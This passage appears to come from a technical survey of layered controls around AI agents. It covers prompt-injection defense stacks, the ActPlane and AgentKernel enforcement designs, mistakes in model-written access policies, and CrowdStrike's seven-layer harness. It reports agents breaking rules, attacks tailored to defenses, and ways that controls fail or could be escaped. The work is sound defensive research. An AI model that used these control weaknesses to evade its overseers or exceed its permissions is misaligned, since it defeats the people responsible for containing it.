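|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% | 1.0 |
| Two: boundary markers and a limit on available tools | 77.5% | 0.4% | 0.6 |
| Four: text markers, two text cleaners and a check on tool calls | 5.0% | 0.0% | 3.1 |

The four-defense stack stopped every attack mainly because the agent could hardly do anything. It was no safer than the two-defense stack against attackers who knew which defenses they faced, since attacks written for each stack succeeded in 8% of 100 runs against both. The damage to ordinary work varied with the setting. On a different benchmark with a different model, the agent completed 40% of ordinary tasks with four defenses and 85% with two.

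Chen and colleagues examined the 38 ordinary tasks that the four-defense stack failed. Only six failures came from a single defense. Thirty arose from interactions, and two were unclear. They found three recurring problems:

- An early defense removes or changes information that a later step needs. A defense that paraphrases text changed a message that the user wanted posted word for word.
- The defenses run in the wrong order. One defense added markers to the title "Help me", which made it long enough for a cleaner to examine. The cleaner removed "Help" as an instruction, and the agent wrote only "me" in the file. Running the cleaner first solved the problem.
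- A defense changes too much. The same markers altered a file's identification number, so the tool couldn't find the file.

Keeping a record of where each piece of text came from, even after cleaning, raised the four-defense stack's completion rate from 5% to 35%, with no successful attacks. The higher rate is still less than half the undefended agent's.

They turned such repairs into 11 rules, such as keeping the user's original request at every decision point. OpenAI's Codex then used the rules to repair six pairs of defenses that had not been used to write them. Completion of ordinary tasks rose from 66.7% to 100%, compared with 85.4% when Codex had only the source code. Each pair faced only eight ordinary tasks, and no attack had succeeded even before the repairs, so the test shows that the rules restored usefulness but not that they improved security.

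### ActPlane: kernel rules with an explanation

Another way to combine controls is to pass information about the user's intent to a control that can enforce it, which narrows the semantic gap.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, studied 2,116 statements in the instruction files that 64 software projects provide for agents. About 74% of the rules that the system could observe depended on the project or the current task, so a fixed list written in advance couldn't cover them. ActPlane lets an agent fill in the details:

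1. Before the agent starts, a trusted process loads ActPlane and any rules that the agent must not change.
2. An agent reads the project and translates its instructions, such as "run the tests before committing", into a small rule language. For an npm project, a rule adapted from the paper might be `kill exec "git" "commit" unless after exec "npm" "test" exits 0`. This stops a commit unless the tests have run and passed.
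3. A compiler converts the rules into tables for an eBPF program in the kernel. The program attaches labels to processes, files and connections, and passes the labels on as data moves. A process that reads a secret file receives that file's label, and a rule can then stop it from using the network.
4. If an event breaks a rule, ActPlane can notify the agent, block the operation before it happens, or kill the process afterwards.
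5. The agent receives the reason, for example that it must run the tests first, and can correct its approach.

The agent can add rules for itself and the processes it starts, but it can't weaken those it inherited.

In 114 recorded sessions where an agent broke a rule, the agent corrected itself in 86 with ActPlane and in 27 with the same kernel engine but no explanations. With each of three controls at the prompt or tool-call level, it corrected itself in 38 to 44, and these controls almost always failed when a script or another file hid the forbidden action. However, adding explanations also increased wrongful interventions, from one to 18 of the 76 sessions where the agent was following the rules.

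A separate safety test used 361 office and personal-assistant tasks. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 of them. ActPlane prevented the unsafe behavior in 78 of those 106 tasks (74%). It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. The 28 cases it missed involved harmful messages, harmful file contents, and changes inside a service that ActPlane couldn't observe.

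These tasks directly asked for something unsafe, and another agent wrote the rules from the task description. That makes the danger easier to anticipate than in case A, where the request to run the tests mentions neither an SSH key nor a network connection. A standing rule against reading the key would still work there.

ActPlane slowed a replayed agent session by 1.9% with 32 rules loaded. It slowed a more demanding workload, compiling the Linux kernel, by up to 8.4% with 100 rules. Neither measurement triggered any rules.

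### AgentKernel: an allowlist computed for each action

ActPlane starts from written instructions. *AgentKernel* instead calculates what each tool may do from the agent's identity, the tool's declared needs and the sources of the data involved:

1. Fixed rules compare the tool's declared needs with the agent's permissions. A cryptographic signature protects the upper limit on those permissions.
2. If the rules can't decide, a language model judges whether the action fits the user's goal, and it may ask a person.
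3. A privileged program calculates an allowlist of file paths and network destinations. It installs the list in the kernel before the tool's process starts, and child processes inherit it.
4. After the tool finishes, another check compares the record of what happened with the agent's plan.

The permissions are an intersection,

S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx,

so an action must be on the developer's list, the operator's list and the list for the current context. Suppose the developer of an agent allows access to the project folder, the package server and email. The operator removes email, and the context of a test run requires only the project folder. The test script then gets only that folder. In case A, it could neither read the SSH key nor send it anywhere, even though nobody had inspected the script.

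AgentKernel is a design without experimental results, and it assumes that the agent has no other route to its model, tools or storage. Its parts can also fail together, because they all use labels that record where data came from. The paper acknowledges that wrong labels can produce an allowlist that permits too much. The signed upper limit would still apply, so the damage depends on how narrow that limit is.

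### When the intent was misread

A kernel enforces a mistaken rule as reliably as a correct one. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a request to let developers read project files. A language model might write a rule that allows everything matching `project-*` instead of `project-data/*`. If the company also has a `project-payroll` folder, developers can read it.

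Such errors can be common. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested a model that wrote each policy in one attempt. Of the policies meant to forbid something, 62.5% were wrong, often because the model didn't explicitly ban the action and only left it without permission. Of the policies that depended on who owned a resource, 60% lacked that condition. A rule without it would allow case C, because it would accept any valid token without checking whose it was.

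A rule can compile and still be wrong. All 607 rules in one ActPlane test compiled after at most one retry, but in the tests of agent behavior, some were too narrow and missed violations. Others were too broad and caused 17 of the 18 wrongful interventions. After the agent that wrote the rules saw the missed violations and revised the rules once, detection rose from 77.2% to 94.7%. The second test reused the missed cases, so detection would probably improve less on new cases.

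A single misreading can also make several controls fail together. If one model's interpretation of the request sets both the tool-call policy and the kernel allowlist, a mistake in that interpretation can lead both controls to allow the same wrong action. Checking that the two agree would not reveal the mistake. *AutoCedar* (2026), a system for writing access policies, therefore fills in missing parts of the user's intent and has them reviewed before it writes the policy.

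An attacker may also cause the misreading. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) warns that a manipulated task description could lead a model to grant excessive permissions. The model could also grant write access to a live database for a task that only needs to read it. To reduce both problems, the operator can set an upper limit on permissions before the task that no later interpretation can exceed, and the model that writes the task's rules can work from the user's request before anyone reads outside material.

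### CrowdStrike's seven layers

The security company CrowdStrike runs agents that look for software flaws and imitate attackers. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes seven layers of control around them:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| 1. Network | Blocks all outside destinations except those on a list |
| 2. Virtual machine | Separates the agent from the host computer |
| 3. Containers and system call filters | Separate untrusted code from the harness |
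| 4. Process sandbox and proxy | Limit files and hosts, and keep credentials outside |
| 5. Tool-call policy | Allows only named tools with approved arguments |
| 6. Command policy | Allows, logs, blocks or sends a command to a person |
| 7. Resource limits | Cap time, spending, requests and parallel activity |

The first four layers contain everything the agent does, whatever tool it uses. Layers 5 and 6 each cover one route, so neither catches what the other misses. The command policy doesn't have to recognize every dangerous command, because an unfamiliar one still runs inside the sandbox and the virtual machine. If nobody answers a request for approval in time, the system denies it.

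Some of the layers that CrowdStrike calls independent rely on the same kernel. A flaw in the kernel inside the virtual machine could defeat both the containers and the process sandbox, leaving the virtual machine and the network limits to contain the agent. CrowdStrike also notes that some layers may be inactive in a particular experiment.

The company reports that none of its agents has escaped. It doesn't give the number of attempts or the share of legitimate actions that the layers blocked, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. The design also suits its purpose better than it would suit an ordinary coding agent, because it blocks uploads to code hosts, publication of packages and most messages to other people, which users often want from an agent.

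### Dividing the decisions

A designer can use these findings to choose which control should make each decision. The order of the steps matters because each one leaves fewer decisions for later steps.

1. Remove access that the task doesn't need. If the developer's SSH key isn't on the machine, no control has to recognize an attempt to steal it. List the remaining effects that nobody could undo.
2. Give fixed rules every decision that has the same answer in every task, and enforce each rule where all routes to the effect meet. A file rule belongs in the kernel, while a rule about who may use a token belongs on the server that accepts it. Wang and Zheng divide the work inside their sandbox this way. The kernel enforces rules that don't depend on what happens during the run, and a small supervisor handles those that do.
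3. Calculate narrower limits for the current task from the user's request. They may reduce the permissions from step 2 but never extend them.
4. Give a reviewing model the decisions that depend on context. Fixed rules are a better partner for it than a second model, because their mistakes overlap less. The reviewer also needs the user's original request, unchanged by any text filter.
5. Leave to people the decisions that are both rare and serious. Chu recommends mandatory human review for irreversible actions. The request should describe the effect and not just the command, and silence should mean no.

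| Who decides | When | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The answer doesn't depend on the task | Reading SSH keys, changing the agent's own limits, spending above a cap |
| Reviewing model | The answer depends on the request, and the operator can tolerate some mistakes | Whether a setup step fits the request, whether to delete a file that has a backup |
| Person | A mistake would be serious and hard to reverse, or permission is missing | Publishing a package, sending private data to a new recipient |

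The right person to ask for permission isn't always the user. In case C, the developer can't give permission to use a colleague's token, so the request should go to the colleague or whoever manages the package server.

The designer then has to test the whole combination on ordinary tasks and on attacks written for that combination. Switching off one control at a time shows what each one adds. For example, if the sandbox stops nothing when the reviewing model is off, it isn't backing up the reviewing model. The designer should count requests for human review separately, and include some dangerous ones to measure how often people refuse them.
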